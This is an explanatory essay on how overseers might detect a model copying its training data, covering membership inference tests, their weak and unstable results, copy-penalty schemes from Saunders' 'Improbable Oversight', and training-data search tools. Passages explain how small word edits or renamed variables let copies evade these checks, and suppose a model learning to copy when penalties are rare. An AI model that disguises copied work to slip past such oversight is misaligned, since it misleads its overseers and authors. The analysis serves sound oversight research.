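In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues were the first to run LiRA on language models at a roughly realistic scale. They trained more than 4,000 models on C4, a public collection of web text. The models had the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and between 10 million and 1 billion parameters (weights).

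Each experiment started with a pool of twice as many texts as one model would train on, and every reference model trained on a random half. Each text was therefore in the training data of about half the reference models, so one set of models was enough to test every text in the pool. The random split also removes the differences in dates and vocabulary between members and non-members that spoiled the early benchmarks.

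To choose the number of reference models, they attacked a model with 140 million parameters and 7 million training texts. Going from 1 reference model to 8 raised the AUC by 13.3%, and going from 8 to 64 raised it by another 7.6%. Going from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%, so they settled on 128. They then tested models of several sizes, each trained on its data once, with 20 training tokens per parameter. This is the "Chinchilla" ratio, an estimate of how much text makes the best use of a given training budget.

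| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of LiRA | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

So the signal exists, but even with 128 reference models the AUC stayed below 0.7. The variation across model sizes is harder to interpret. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly the same result at every size, and they mention small differences between training runs and the choice of the Chinchilla ratio as possible reasons. When they trained every size on the same 8.3 million or so texts and repeated the experiment 16 times, the true positive rate rose steadily with size. The table is therefore better evidence that the AUC stays below 0.7 than that billion-parameter models are especially hard to test.

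Repeating the training data helped the test more than anything else the researchers tried. A model with 44 million parameters gave an AUC of 0.620 after one epoch on its whole dataset, and 0.744 after two epochs on half the data, which is the same number of training tokens. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first epoch to 0.797 after the tenth. These gains are of little use to an accuser who needs to be nearly certain, because at very low false positive rates the second epoch brought no clear increase in the share of members that the test found, and in some cases the share fell.

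Among the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for the 140-million-parameter model, Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between a text's score and the probability that the model would recite it. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50. Even for the training text that was easiest to extract, a single attempt would succeed about once in 100,000, and a 90% chance of success would take about 230,000 attempts. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) had earlier measured recitation directly and found that it increases with the size of the model, the number of copies of a text in the data, and the length of the prompt.

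These models were small and had gone through their data once. The results of Carlini and colleagues suggest that models would recite more if they were larger or if texts were repeated in their training data. But an overseer can't substitute one test for the other. A model may be unable to continue the opening lines of a novel it trained on, so prompting it with those lines and getting something else doesn't show that the novel was absent from its training data.

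### Why a single verdict can flip

An AUC of 0.68 describes how well a test ranks millions of texts, but an overseer with a candidate source needs a verdict on one. Hayes and colleagues therefore estimated the probability that LiRA would recognise individual members. For many texts it was close to one half, and the estimates varied with an average standard deviation of 0.143. Changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the training batches, could reverse a verdict. The final version of the study, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), reports the stronger finding that training randomness makes many decisions "statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip".

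The lighthouse example shows where the instability comes from. With the numbers above, LiRA classifies the sentence as a member if its loss is below 3.75, halfway between the two means. Suppose the sentence is a member, and the developer retrains the model on the same data in a different order. The loss will vary around 3.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so in about 31% of runs it will exceed 3.75 and LiRA will miss the sentence. If training on the sentence lowered its loss by only 0.02 instead of 0.10, LiRA would miss it in about 46% of runs.

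The AUC can still be better than chance, because it may average over texts on which the test works well and texts on which it doesn't work at all. For example, the two bell curves might coincide for four texts in five, so that the ratio is always 1 and any verdict is a guess. For the remaining fifth, the curves might be far apart, so that the test gives a high ratio to 95% of the members and a low ratio to 95% of the non-members. A random member would then score above a random non-member 34% of the time and tie with it 64% of the time. Counting a tie as half, the AUC would be 0.66, which is close to several of the figures in the table, although the test would be useless for 80% of the texts.

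In this invented case, the overseer could see which texts the test gave no evidence about, because their ratios would be 1. Real scores don't identify the unreliable results so clearly. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, only 713 were members, in a pool where half of all texts were members. This is probably because the overseer estimates each curve from about 64 losses, and a curve fitted to so few points is least reliable far from its middle, where the extreme ratios come from. Searching a pool of 14 million texts for the highest scores will pick out many of these errors.

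Adding reference models locates the two curves more precisely but doesn't solve the problem, because there is still only one loss from the model under test, and that loss depends partly on random variation in a single training run. A developer could average out this variation by training the tested model many times, but users would still have received their text from one particular copy.

### How much a model can store

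Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, offer an explanation for these weak signals, which is that a model has limited room for individual texts. They measure memorisation by compression. If a model gives a text the probability $p$, a suitable program can use the model to encode the text in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. Part of the saving comes from general knowledge. A model that can do arithmetic will predict the value of $2^{100}$ even if the sum was never in its data. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the model with a reference model $r$ that stands for general knowledge of such texts, and count only what the tested model saves beyond that:

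$$\text{mem}(x) = \max\{0,\ \log_2 p_\theta(x) - \log_2 p_r(x)\}$$

To find the upper limit, they trained small models on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information. As they added strings, the amount a model stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83.

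According to Morris and colleagues, one model from 2024 has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits. Spread evenly over the training data, this is 0.0019 bits per token, or 190 bits for a novel of 100,000 tokens, about enough to store 24 letters. Real models don't spread their memory evenly. They use far more of it on much-quoted passages, which leaves even less for a novel that appeared once.

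Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text and tried to recognise the members by loss alone. They summarise the results in a formula of the form

$$F_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + c_1\,\sigma\big(c_2(C/|D| + c_3)\big)\Big)$$

where $C$ is the capacity of the model in bits, $|D|$ the size of the training set, $\sigma$ an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. $F_1$ combines the share of members that the test finds with the share of flagged texts that really are members, and here 0.5 is guessing. A model with plenty of room for each text scores close to 1, and the score falls to 0.5 as the training set grows.

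They checked the formula on models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, choosing training set sizes for which it predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55. The larger model scored 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55, and the smaller one 0.98, 0.66 and 0.53, so the predictions were close at the ends and too high in the middle. If the texts were 64 tokens long, as in the paper's other experiments, the training sets had about 0.8, 3 and 7 tokens per parameter. At 100 or more tokens per parameter, which the paper calls normal for current language models, the formula predicts 0.5.

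That prediction applies only to the plain loss test on an average text. Hayes and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter. The formula already implies a score close to guessing at that ratio, but LiRA still reached an AUC of 0.699. Their texts were longer, at about 400 tokens on average, and LiRA corrects for differences in difficulty between texts, which make the loss test less accurate. However, the 8-billion-parameter model in the example has 1,875 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times as many as theirs. If capacity limits the test, LiRA should do worse on such a model than it does in the table, although nobody has trained 128 copies of one to check this.

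Hayes and colleagues trained models of 140 million parameters for a single pass through datasets of different sizes. The AUC was highest (0.753) at about 1 million texts and fell below 0.7 for both much smaller and much larger datasets. Capacity alone doesn't explain this, since it would make the smallest dataset the easiest to test. But a model that goes through 50,000 texts only once stops training before it has stored much of them. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models for a million steps.

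Morris and colleagues also found that detecting membership was always easier than confirming it by getting the model to reproduce the text. In some cases their test scored 0.97 while the model could reproduce none of its training texts. Models trained on large datasets without duplicates completed training texts word for word about as often as texts they had never trained on, so a correct completion was no evidence that the text was in the data.

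### The cost of 128 training runs

Training 128 reference models, each with the same size and amount of data as the model under test, takes 128 times as much compute as the original training run. If a developer's largest run occupies its computers for three months, the reference models would occupy the same machines for 32 years. Even an overseer inside a laboratory couldn't justify this for a disputed paragraph, and for the largest model in the table, the test would have reached an AUC of only 0.553.

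Using smaller comparison models can reduce the computation needed. The computation for a training run grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model a tenth of the size with a tenth of the data needs about a hundredth as much, and 128 of them need about as much as 1.28 full runs. But a small model assigns lower probability to most texts than a large one does, and training on those texts affects it differently, so its losses may be a poor guide to what the large model's would have been.

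Another option is to use fewer reference models. The Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA) divides a text's score in the tested model by its average score in the reference models, then checks whether that ratio is unusually high compared with the ratios for many other texts. With four reference models, Hayes and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.643 for RMIA and 0.594 for LiRA. With 64, LiRA scored 0.678 and RMIA 0.658. Four extra training runs would therefore get fairly close to the result of 128, but four is still a lot for a frontier model.

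The later stages of training are more promising, because they usually involve much less text. Suppose that fine-tuning a model on example conversations takes a thousandth of the compute used for pretraining. The overseer could fine-tune the same pretrained model 128 separate times, including the candidate source in half of the runs, with about 13% of the compute of one full run. This would only show whether the source was in the fine-tuning data. If the source could only have come up in the last 5% of pretraining, the overseer could restart from a checkpoint saved just before that, and 128 repetitions would take as much compute as 6.4 full runs. Hayes and colleagues didn't try either shortcut, but they found that texts from late in training were easier to recognise, presumably because there were fewer later updates to overwrite them.

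Before training comparison models, an overseer can compare the model's average loss on its training texts with its loss on fresh texts of the same kind. Jebreel and colleagues report that the ratio of these losses is closely related to LiRA's success, at least for classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories). If the two losses are nearly equal, LiRA will probably identify few training texts.

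The texts that LiRA most confidently identified as training data also tended to be long and to contain unusual words. Both traits would help with a novel, which is hundreds of times longer than a typical page in C4 and offers many passages to test. The gain will be smaller than the number of passages suggests, because a model that happens to predict one chapter well will probably predict the author's other chapters well too.

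Anyone who can train 128 comparable models normally has the training data and can look the source up directly. The test makes most sense where the records are incomplete, or where the overseer wants to know whether a text known to be in the data affected the model. In both cases, the overseer has to decide what "without the text" means. The gains from repetition came from experiments that included either every copy of a text in a model's data or none. If the overseer removes only the novel and leaves the web pages that quote it, the two bell curves for a much-quoted passage will nearly coincide, and the ratio will stay close to 1 even if the tested model has memorized the passage.

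## What a negative membership test proves

Suppose an author names her novel as the possible source of a model's output, and a membership test classifies the novel as a non-member. How far this result clears the model depends on the test's miss rate. Researchers mostly report results at false positive rates of about 1%, which suits someone trying to show that a text was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) goes further, with a method that limits the share of flagged texts that are really non-members.

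When the threshold is set to avoid false accusations, a negative result is almost no evidence that a text is a non-member. For example, a test that flags 5% of members and 1% of non-members leaves 95% of members and 99% of non-members unflagged. If the novel had a 50% chance of being a member before the test, a negative result lowers that chance only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.99), or 49%. An overseer who wants to clear texts has to lower the threshold until hardly any members score below it, and clear only the texts that do.

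### The price of a 1% miss rate

An invented example shows the downside of this. Suppose non-members' scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and members' scores follow the same curve shifted up by $d$. Real scores are less tidy, but the steps are the same.

1. Find the shift. The difference between a random member's score and a random non-member's has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the AUC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. For an AUC of 0.68, the average that zlib reached on OLMo 2, $d$ is 0.661.
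2. Set the threshold. One percent of a bell curve lies more than 2.326 standard deviations below its mean. For a miss rate of 1%, the overseer can therefore clear only texts that score below 0.661 − 2.326, or −1.665.
3. Count the non-members below the threshold. $\Phi(-1.665)$ is 0.048, so the test clears about 5% of innocent texts.
4. Update the probability. If half of all texts are members, a cleared text is a member with probability 0.01/(0.01 + 0.048), or 17%.

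The other 95% of innocent texts get no certificate, and the probability that an uncleared text is a member moves only from 50% to 51%. The same steps for other AUCs give these figures:

| AUC | Innocent texts cleared at a 1% miss rate | Chance that a cleared text is a member (50% before the test) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.59 | 2% | 31% |
| 0.68 | 5% | 17% |
| 0.86 | 21% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 2% |

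A certificate from the last row would be useful, but the tests that need no comparison models have reached such AUCs only on unusual material such as school maths problems. A stricter threshold doesn't make a weak test useful either. At an AUC of 0.68, the threshold would have to be so strict that it cleared only about one non-member text in 20 billion before a cleared text had a 1% chance of membership. That estimate also assumes a bell curve, which is unreliable so far from its middle.

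*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compared members' and non-members' scores after subtracting the difference in their means. The two distributions matched closely over the central 80% but were not identical, and even the 1% threshold for clearing texts lies outside that range, in the tail.

The AUC alone doesn't determine how much a negative result proves. In the earlier invented case where LiRA worked on one text in five and was useless for the rest, the AUC was 0.66. An overseer who cleared only texts with a low ratio would wrongly clear 5% of the members in the useful fifth, or 1% of all members, and correctly clear 95% of the non-members in that fifth, or 19% of all non-members. A cleared text would then have a 5% chance of being a member instead of 17%, even though the AUC is slightly lower. Researchers would have to report how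 many non-members a test clears while wrongly clearing few members before anyone could use it for certificates.

Pooling documents helps a good deal. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of OLMo 2, finds that error rates are too high to support an accusation based on most single documents, but that a few dozen documents are enough to support a claim that a developer used a whole collection. In the bell-curve example, averaging the scores of 36 documents makes the shift six times as large relative to the spread. A test set to miss 1% of the collections used in training then clears 95% of those that were not used. This assumes that the scores are independent and that the collection is either entirely in the training data or entirely absent, so pooling could help a newspaper with a large archive but not an author with one novel. The study also measured an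 effect of training that the tests largely failed to detect, so when a test finds nothing in a single document, the most likely explanation may be that the test is weak.

### Running the test on the output

If an overseer has no candidate source, testing the output itself is unlikely to show whether it was copied. The model's own text tends to have a low loss whether or not it copies anything, because the program that writes the output selects tokens to which the model gives high probability.

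Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, measured how badly this misleads the tests. They took members and non-members from the MIMIR benchmark and tested GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model trained on the Pile. They then replaced the human non-members with machine-written ones, giving a model the first 30 tokens of each non-member and letting it write a continuation of up to 200 tokens. For the Wikipedia texts, the AUCs were:

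| Non-members written by | Loss | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | Second model as reference | zlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.657 | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.606 | 0.623 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B, the model under test | 0.238 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.061 | 0.687 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.198 | 0.169 | 0.126 | 0.593 | 0.746 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.387 | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.613 | 0.650 |

An AUC of 0.024 means that when a real training document was paired with text GPT-Neo had generated, the training document got the higher membership score only about one time in forty. Most of the tests were also unreliable on text by other models, so an overseer can't avoid the problem by using a second model to score the output.

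Zlib is the exception, but it still isn't a sound test for outputs. Its AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.623 with human-written non-members to 0.958 with continuations by Llama 2, so the score evidently reflected something besides membership. Machine text compresses well, and the zlib score makes short or compressible texts look less like members. This would happen to a copied paragraph that compresses well as much as to an original one.

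*Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under idealised assumptions, the same score is best for detecting both membership and machine-written text, which offers a mathematical reason for the confusion. The score is the ratio $p_\theta(x)/q(x)$, where $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability of the text under the model and $q(x)$ is the probability that human writers would produce it.

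For machine text the proof is short. The text comes either from the model or from people, and a classical theorem, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, establishes that the best test divides its probability under one hypothesis by its probability under the other. For membership, Koike and colleagues imagine a model with unlimited capacity that fits its training data perfectly. Its probability for $x$ then equals the share of training texts that are identical to $x$, or $k/N$ if $x$ occurs $k$ times among $N$ texts. If the developer drew all $N$ texts at random from human writing, $k$ follows a binomial distribution with probability $q$. If the developer included $x$ deliberately and drew the other $N-1$ at random, $k$ is one plus a binomial count. Dividing the two probabilities of $k$ gives

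$$\frac{\binom{N-1}{k-1}\,q^{k-1}(1-q)^{N-k}}{\binom{N}{k}\,q^{k}(1-q)^{N-k}} = \frac{k}{Nq} = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{q(x)}$$

which is the same ratio.

The assumptions matter for an overseer. A model whose probabilities match the frequencies of its training texts gives every other text a probability of zero, so it can only reproduce its training texts. In that limit all machine text is copied, so one score detects both training data and machine text. Real models write mostly new sentences, and Koike and colleagues note that other scores may beat the ratio for models that go through their data once. Their experiments are better evidence about real models. They ranked 15 methods on membership inference and on machine-text detection, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.66. Binoculars, which was designed to detect machine text, had the best average on both tasks. A more accurate membership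 test may therefore be no better for judging outputs, because it may also be more sensitive to machine text.

*MGI* (Zhao, Meintz and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with image generators, where existing membership tests often failed to tell a model's training images from images it had generated. On the image model RAR, a test called ICAS caught 72.5% of the training images when it flagged 1% of unseen natural images. When the researchers replaced the unseen images with RAR's own and again allowed 1% false positives, ICAS caught none. On two versions of Stable Diffusion, the same change cut the detection rates of two tests from between 31% and 36% to zero. The model VAR was a partial exception, with ICAS still catching 61.9% of its training images.

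Zhao and colleagues also built a method that separated the two groups almost perfectly. Their image generators include an autoencoder, which compresses an image and reconstructs it. A generated image has already passed through the autoencoder's decoder, so compressing and reconstructing it again introduces less error than it does for a photograph. Ordinary language models have no autoencoder, and the method wouldn't help much with judging originality even if they did. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 169 training images that RAR had memorised and the near-duplicates that RAR produced, and it distinguished the originals from the near-duplicates with an AUC of 0.975. It correctly labelled the near-duplicates as generated, but they were still copies, and an overseer usually already knows that the output came from the model.

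### Running the test on the candidate source

If the overseer tests the candidate source instead, the test can in principle determine whether that source was in the training data, but nothing else. The overseer must also know which source to test. In a library of a million books that the model never trained on, a test with an AUC of 0.68 and a 1% miss rate would fail to rule out about 950,000.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that for large commercial models even a positive result can't convince a third party such as a judge. They define the test's false positive rate by imagining a developer who has collected a dataset that includes the novel and flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. The rate is the share of training runs without the novel in which the test would still flag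 it. This rate remains unknown because an accuser has only one finished model and can't rerun the training.

Researchers usually estimate a membership test's false positive rate from other texts that the model didn't train on. Zhang and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. Suppose that the model's loss on a particular novel is 0 in half of all training runs without the novel and 1 in the other half, while its loss on every other unseen book is always 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would wrongly flag the novel in half of those runs, but its false positive rate measured on the other books would be zero.

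Choosing more similar texts doesn't fix this. An accuser could compare papers from just before a model's cutoff date with papers from just after it, but the developer may have collected its scientific papers a year earlier, in which case neither group was in the training data. Official cutoff dates are also unreliable. OpenAI, for example, has acknowledged that its training data may include later material.

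Zhang and colleagues argue that even unpublished drafts, which the same author wrote and the developer never had, are a flawed comparison, because publishing a book changes the rest of the web. They imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its data before training a model. The model will still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because it has trained on encyclopedia pages, reviews and fan sites about the books. To measure the false positive rate, somebody would have to rewrite the web as if the hero were Leo Osborne and retrain the model.

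However, that "false positive" is a useful warning when certifying originality. A model that knows the plot from encyclopedia pages can write a disguised copy of the book, so the overseer would want the test to come back positive.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence:

- A publisher can insert a random string, known as a canary, before the text goes online. If a news site adds a random nine-digit number to an article, it can later rank the model's loss on the true number among the losses on all billion possible numbers. At most $k$ numbers can occupy the top $k$ places. If the model didn't train on the true number, and its training didn't depend on which number the site drew, the chance that the true one is among them is at most $k/10^9$. A place in the top thousand would therefore happen by luck at most once in a million times.
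- A publisher can watermark the text by using a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favouring words from one of them. A model trained on enough such text picks up the preference.
- An accuser can get the model to recite a long passage. The chance of a coincidence is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Continuing "1 2 3 4" correctly is therefore no evidence, but continuing a newspaper article word for word for several sentences is very strong evidence.

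In all of these cases the accuser can bound the false positive rate without training another model, but can't bound the miss rate. A developer's cleaning software may strip out a hidden number, the model may not memorise it, and a review that retells the novel's plot won't contain the number.

The argument against accusations also applies to claims that a model wasn't trained on the novel. The miss rate is the share of training runs *with* the novel in which the test would fail to flag it, and an outsider can't run those either. Suppose training on the novel lowers its loss in only half of all runs, while training on any other book always lowers that book's loss. The overseer will then measure a miss rate of zero on the other books, although the true rate for the novel is 50%.

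An overseer inside the laboratory is in a better position than the accuser, because adding a text to a model takes much less compute than removing one. The overseer can briefly train a copy of the finished model on the novel and check whether the test now flags it. If it doesn't, the original negative result was worthless. If it does, that is encouraging, but the check may overstate how well the test detects the novel, because the copy gets no further training in which it could forget the book. It is unclear how much this matters. Hayes and colleagues found texts from late in training easier to recognise, but in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, documents from early in a stage of training left at least as strong a trace at the end of that stage as later ones. The overseer would also have to vary the novel's wording, since the aim is to detect paraphrases and summaries as well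 as the book itself.

A developer's word can't replace such a test. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a developer can construct a "proof of repudiation", a plausible demonstration that its model trained without a certain item, even when the item was in the data. The paper gives efficient algorithms for doing this for every item in a training set. An overseer who didn't watch the training therefore has little reason to accept a later reconstruction of it.

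### Penalties for copying

Perhaps an overseer doesn't need to be sure about any single output if they use the test to reward and penalise a model during training. William Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposed that even a tiny chance of detection can be enough if the penalty is large. He quotes Jeremy Bentham, who held that a punishment should be harsher the less certain it is.

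In Christiano's plagiarism problem, the proposal has the overseer draw some books at random from the library and compare them with the model's work. Suppose the library has a million books, the overseer draws one, and copying gains the model 1 unit of reward. If the penalty for detected copying is 2 million units, the expected loss from copying is 2 units, which is more than the gain. Saunders assumes that an overseer who draws the copied book will always recognise the copy. The calculation also depends on the overseer never mistaking original work for a copy.

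A real test makes both kinds of error. Let $t$ be the chance that the test flags a copy, $f$ the chance that it flags honest work, $P$ the penalty, and $g$ the extra reward that copying brings. If honest work earns $U$, its expected reward is $U - fP$, and that of copying is $U + g - tP$. Honest work is the better choice when

$$U - fP > U + g - tP, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad (t - f)\,P > g$$

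A test that performs no better than chance flags copies and honest work equally often at every threshold, so $t - f$ is zero and no penalty, however large, deters copying.

A membership test on the candidate source fails this condition even if it makes no errors about membership. The training data is fixed before the model writes its story, so the test gives the same result whether or not the model copies the novel, and its $t$ and $f$ as a test for *copying* are equal. A membership test on the output may be worse than useless. Naseh and Mireshghallah found that most of the tests scored GPT-Neo's own sentences as more member-like than real training documents, so a penalty for member-like text would fall harder on the model's own sentences than on an average training document that the model had copied from its prompt. The comparison could come out differently for passages the model has memorized,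 which also have a very low loss. A copier could lower the score further by replacing a few words, since Duan and colleagues found that such edits made members look less member-like than real non-members.

The condition makes more sense for developers, who do choose what goes into the data. Suppose a regulator fines developers for training on a novel without permission, and uses the test with an AUC of 0.68 from the bell-curve example:

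| Threshold | Flagged if used ($t$) | Flagged if not used ($f$) | Fine must exceed | Expected loss of an honest developer at that fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the two means | 63% | 37% | 3.9 × the gain | 1.4 × the gain |
| 1% false positive rate | 4.8% | 1% | 26 × the gain | 0.26 × the gain |
| 0.01% false positive rate | 0.11% | 0.01% | 980 × the gain | 0.10 × the gain |

Flagging developers rarely and fining them heavily treats honest developers better, as long as the bell curves are accurate in the tail. But at the strictest threshold, the few honest developers whom the test flags each pay a fine 980 times what a cheat would have gained.

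Rare detection creates another problem when the penalty is used to train a model. According to a comment on *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, if the chance of drawing the right book is below one in a billion, the penalty will never occur during training, and the model will turn out exactly as if there were no penalty. A model needs about $\text{Var}(R)/\varepsilon^2$ examples to learn the average of a reward $R$ to within $\varepsilon$. In the example with a million books, the variance is about $10^{-6} \times (2\times 10^{6})^2$, or 4 million, so learning the average to within half a unit would take about 16 million copied works.

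Someone replies in the same discussion that a sufficiently intelligent model wouldn't need to receive the penalty, because it could work out the expected reward from how the overseer computes it. The commenter answers that a model trained on rewards comes to care only about those that occur in training. The overseer could instead show the model made-up cases of plagiarism with their penalties, but the model might then learn to avoid only the kinds of copying in the examples.

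Saunders also considers a model that cannot tell whether its work resembles some unfamiliar book. Such a model would choose to write about an obscure blog post over Shakespeare, because the risk of accidentally repeating an earlier critic is much higher with Shakespeare. According to another comment, a model that expects its honest work to look like a rare case of plagiarism might even do best to copy as obviously as possible, since the penalty is smallest where detection is easiest. The reply is that obvious plagiarism is at least easy to notice, and that the model would still choose to submit nothing.

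The discussion ends by suggesting a way to handle false positives. The overseer first collects examples of clearly acceptable work, then penalises only outputs that match more books than those examples do on average. This estimates $f$ from the condition above and allows for it in advance. The overseer would need examples that are known to be original and are on subjects as heavily written about as Shakespeare.

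## Searching the training data for the source

An overseer who has the training data can search it for a text instead of guessing from the model's losses whether the text was included. Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so search engines for training data index the text first, and each query then takes milliseconds or seconds. But these fast searches look for shared wording, so they can miss a disguised copy, which may have very little.

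### Finding a phrase in a trillion tokens

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built their search engine on a *suffix array*, which is a list of all the positions in the data, sorted by the text that starts there. For a corpus of seven words, "the old keeper taught the old geese", with the words numbered from 0 to 6, the list looks like this:

| Row | Starts at word | Text from there on |
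|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | geese |
| 2 | 2 | keeper taught the old geese |
| 3 | 5 | old geese |
| 4 | 1 | old keeper taught the old geese |
| 5 | 3 | taught the old geese |
| 6 | 4 | the old geese |
| 7 | 0 | the old keeper taught the old geese |

To find "the old", the program looks at the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase belongs above or below, and repeats this with the half that remains. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list. Here they are in rows 6 and 7, so the phrase occurs twice, at words 4 and 0. Searching a trillion tokens takes only about 40 steps, because halving a trillion 40 times leaves about one.

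The index needs 7 bytes per token. For a public collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index took up 10 terabytes, and one computer with 128 processor cores built it in about two days. Counting the occurrences of a phrase took less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase was.

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) shrank the index to 44% of the size of the text. Their program stores only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and computes the others as needed from a compressed rearrangement of the text. One machine indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days. Searches are slower, and counting the occurrences of a 1,000-character string can take 25 seconds. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, a public web archive of about 1,000 terabytes, would take 1,200 machine-days on ordinary processors. The cost of an index is therefore no obstacle for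 a developer who can afford to train a large model.

### From a response to its matches

An overseer with a whole story doesn't know which of its phrases to look up. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, solved this for the open OLMo models, whose largest version has 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. Their program takes a model's response and goes through five steps:

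1. From each token of the response, find the longest run that occurs word for word in the training data. Drop runs that lie inside longer ones. A run may not continue past a full stop or a line break.
2. For each run, multiply together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Keep the runs with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the response. These tend to be long or to contain rare words.
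3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each run.
4. Merge runs that overlap, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by BM25, a standard keyword-search score, with the prompt and the response together as the query.

Although a response contains a great many possible runs, the first step needs only one lookup per starting token because the list is sorted. Suppose the response contains "the old goose". The seven-word corpus doesn't contain this phrase, but it would belong between rows 6 and 7 of the list. The text that shares the longest beginning with it must be directly above or below that place. Both neighbours begin with "the old", so the longest match is two words.

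On 98 real conversations, with responses of 458 tokens on average, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds per response.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues built the program for curious readers, and an overseer would have to change it. For a response of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 matching runs of words and discards the rest, so text that isn't highlighted may still match the training data. An overseer would need the full output of the first step. The ranking is also rough, since GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated only 55% of the top five documents as relevant to the conversation. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the response, because the program only establishes that the same words appear in both.

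### How much overlap counts

The overseer still needs a rule that turns matches into a verdict. The strictest common one calls a text a member if it shares a single n-gram with any training document. Others use the share of the text's n-grams that occur somewhere in the data,

$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of the text's n-grams that occur in the data}}{\text{number of the text's n-grams}}$$

Xu and colleagues use strings of 50 characters and call a text clean if $\eta$ is below 20% and dirty if it is at least 80%. Shi, Xiang and colleagues selected non-members with the same 20% limit, and these texts still shared an average of 5.31% of their 13-grams with the training data.

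Such rules react sharply to small edits. Suppose someone copies a passage of 100 tokens, which contains 88 different 13-grams, and replaces a few tokens:

| Tokens replaced | Tokens unchanged | 13-grams that still match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% |
| One in the middle | 99 | 85% |
| Every 20th | 95 | 40% |
| Every 13th | 93 | 0% |

In the last row, 93 of the 100 tokens are the same, and the rule would still call the passage a non-member.

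Near-duplicate search is more forgiving. It treats each text as a set of short n-grams and compares the sets by their Jaccard similarity,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

which is the number of n-grams in both texts divided by the number in either. With 3-grams, the passage in the last row has a similarity of 0.65 to the original, far more than two unrelated passages would have. Comparing an output with billions of documents in this way would be slow, so programs use a shortcut called MinHash. The program assigns a random number to every n-gram and records the lowest number in each text. The chance that two texts have the same lowest number is exactly $J$. A hundred rounds with fresh random numbers give each text a short fingerprint, and about 65 of the 100 entries would agree for the edited passage.

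This search fails when a text borrows only a little from a long document. A 500-word passage contains about 0.5% of the n-grams in a 100,000-word novel, so the two fingerprints will rarely match anywhere. The overseer can avoid this by splitting the novel into passages. Splitting doesn't help if the borrowed text was thoroughly reworded or translated, because it then shares few n-grams with the source except names.

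Programs are especially easy to disguise by renaming their identifiers, the names that programmers give to variables and functions. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code altered in this way. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100% if the true source always comes first and 50% if it always comes second. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method, HST, with excerpts of 7 tokens, but scored 30 to 45 points lower than HST with excerpts of more than 15 tokens. Longer excerpts made the search worse because each renamed variable cuts a match in two, and the short pieces that remain occur in many programs.

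Searches for proofs probably have the same weakness. A searcher trying to settle whether a model had trained on a solution to the contest problem behind Erdős problem 397 would need to find versions that use different variable names and perhaps put the steps in a different order.

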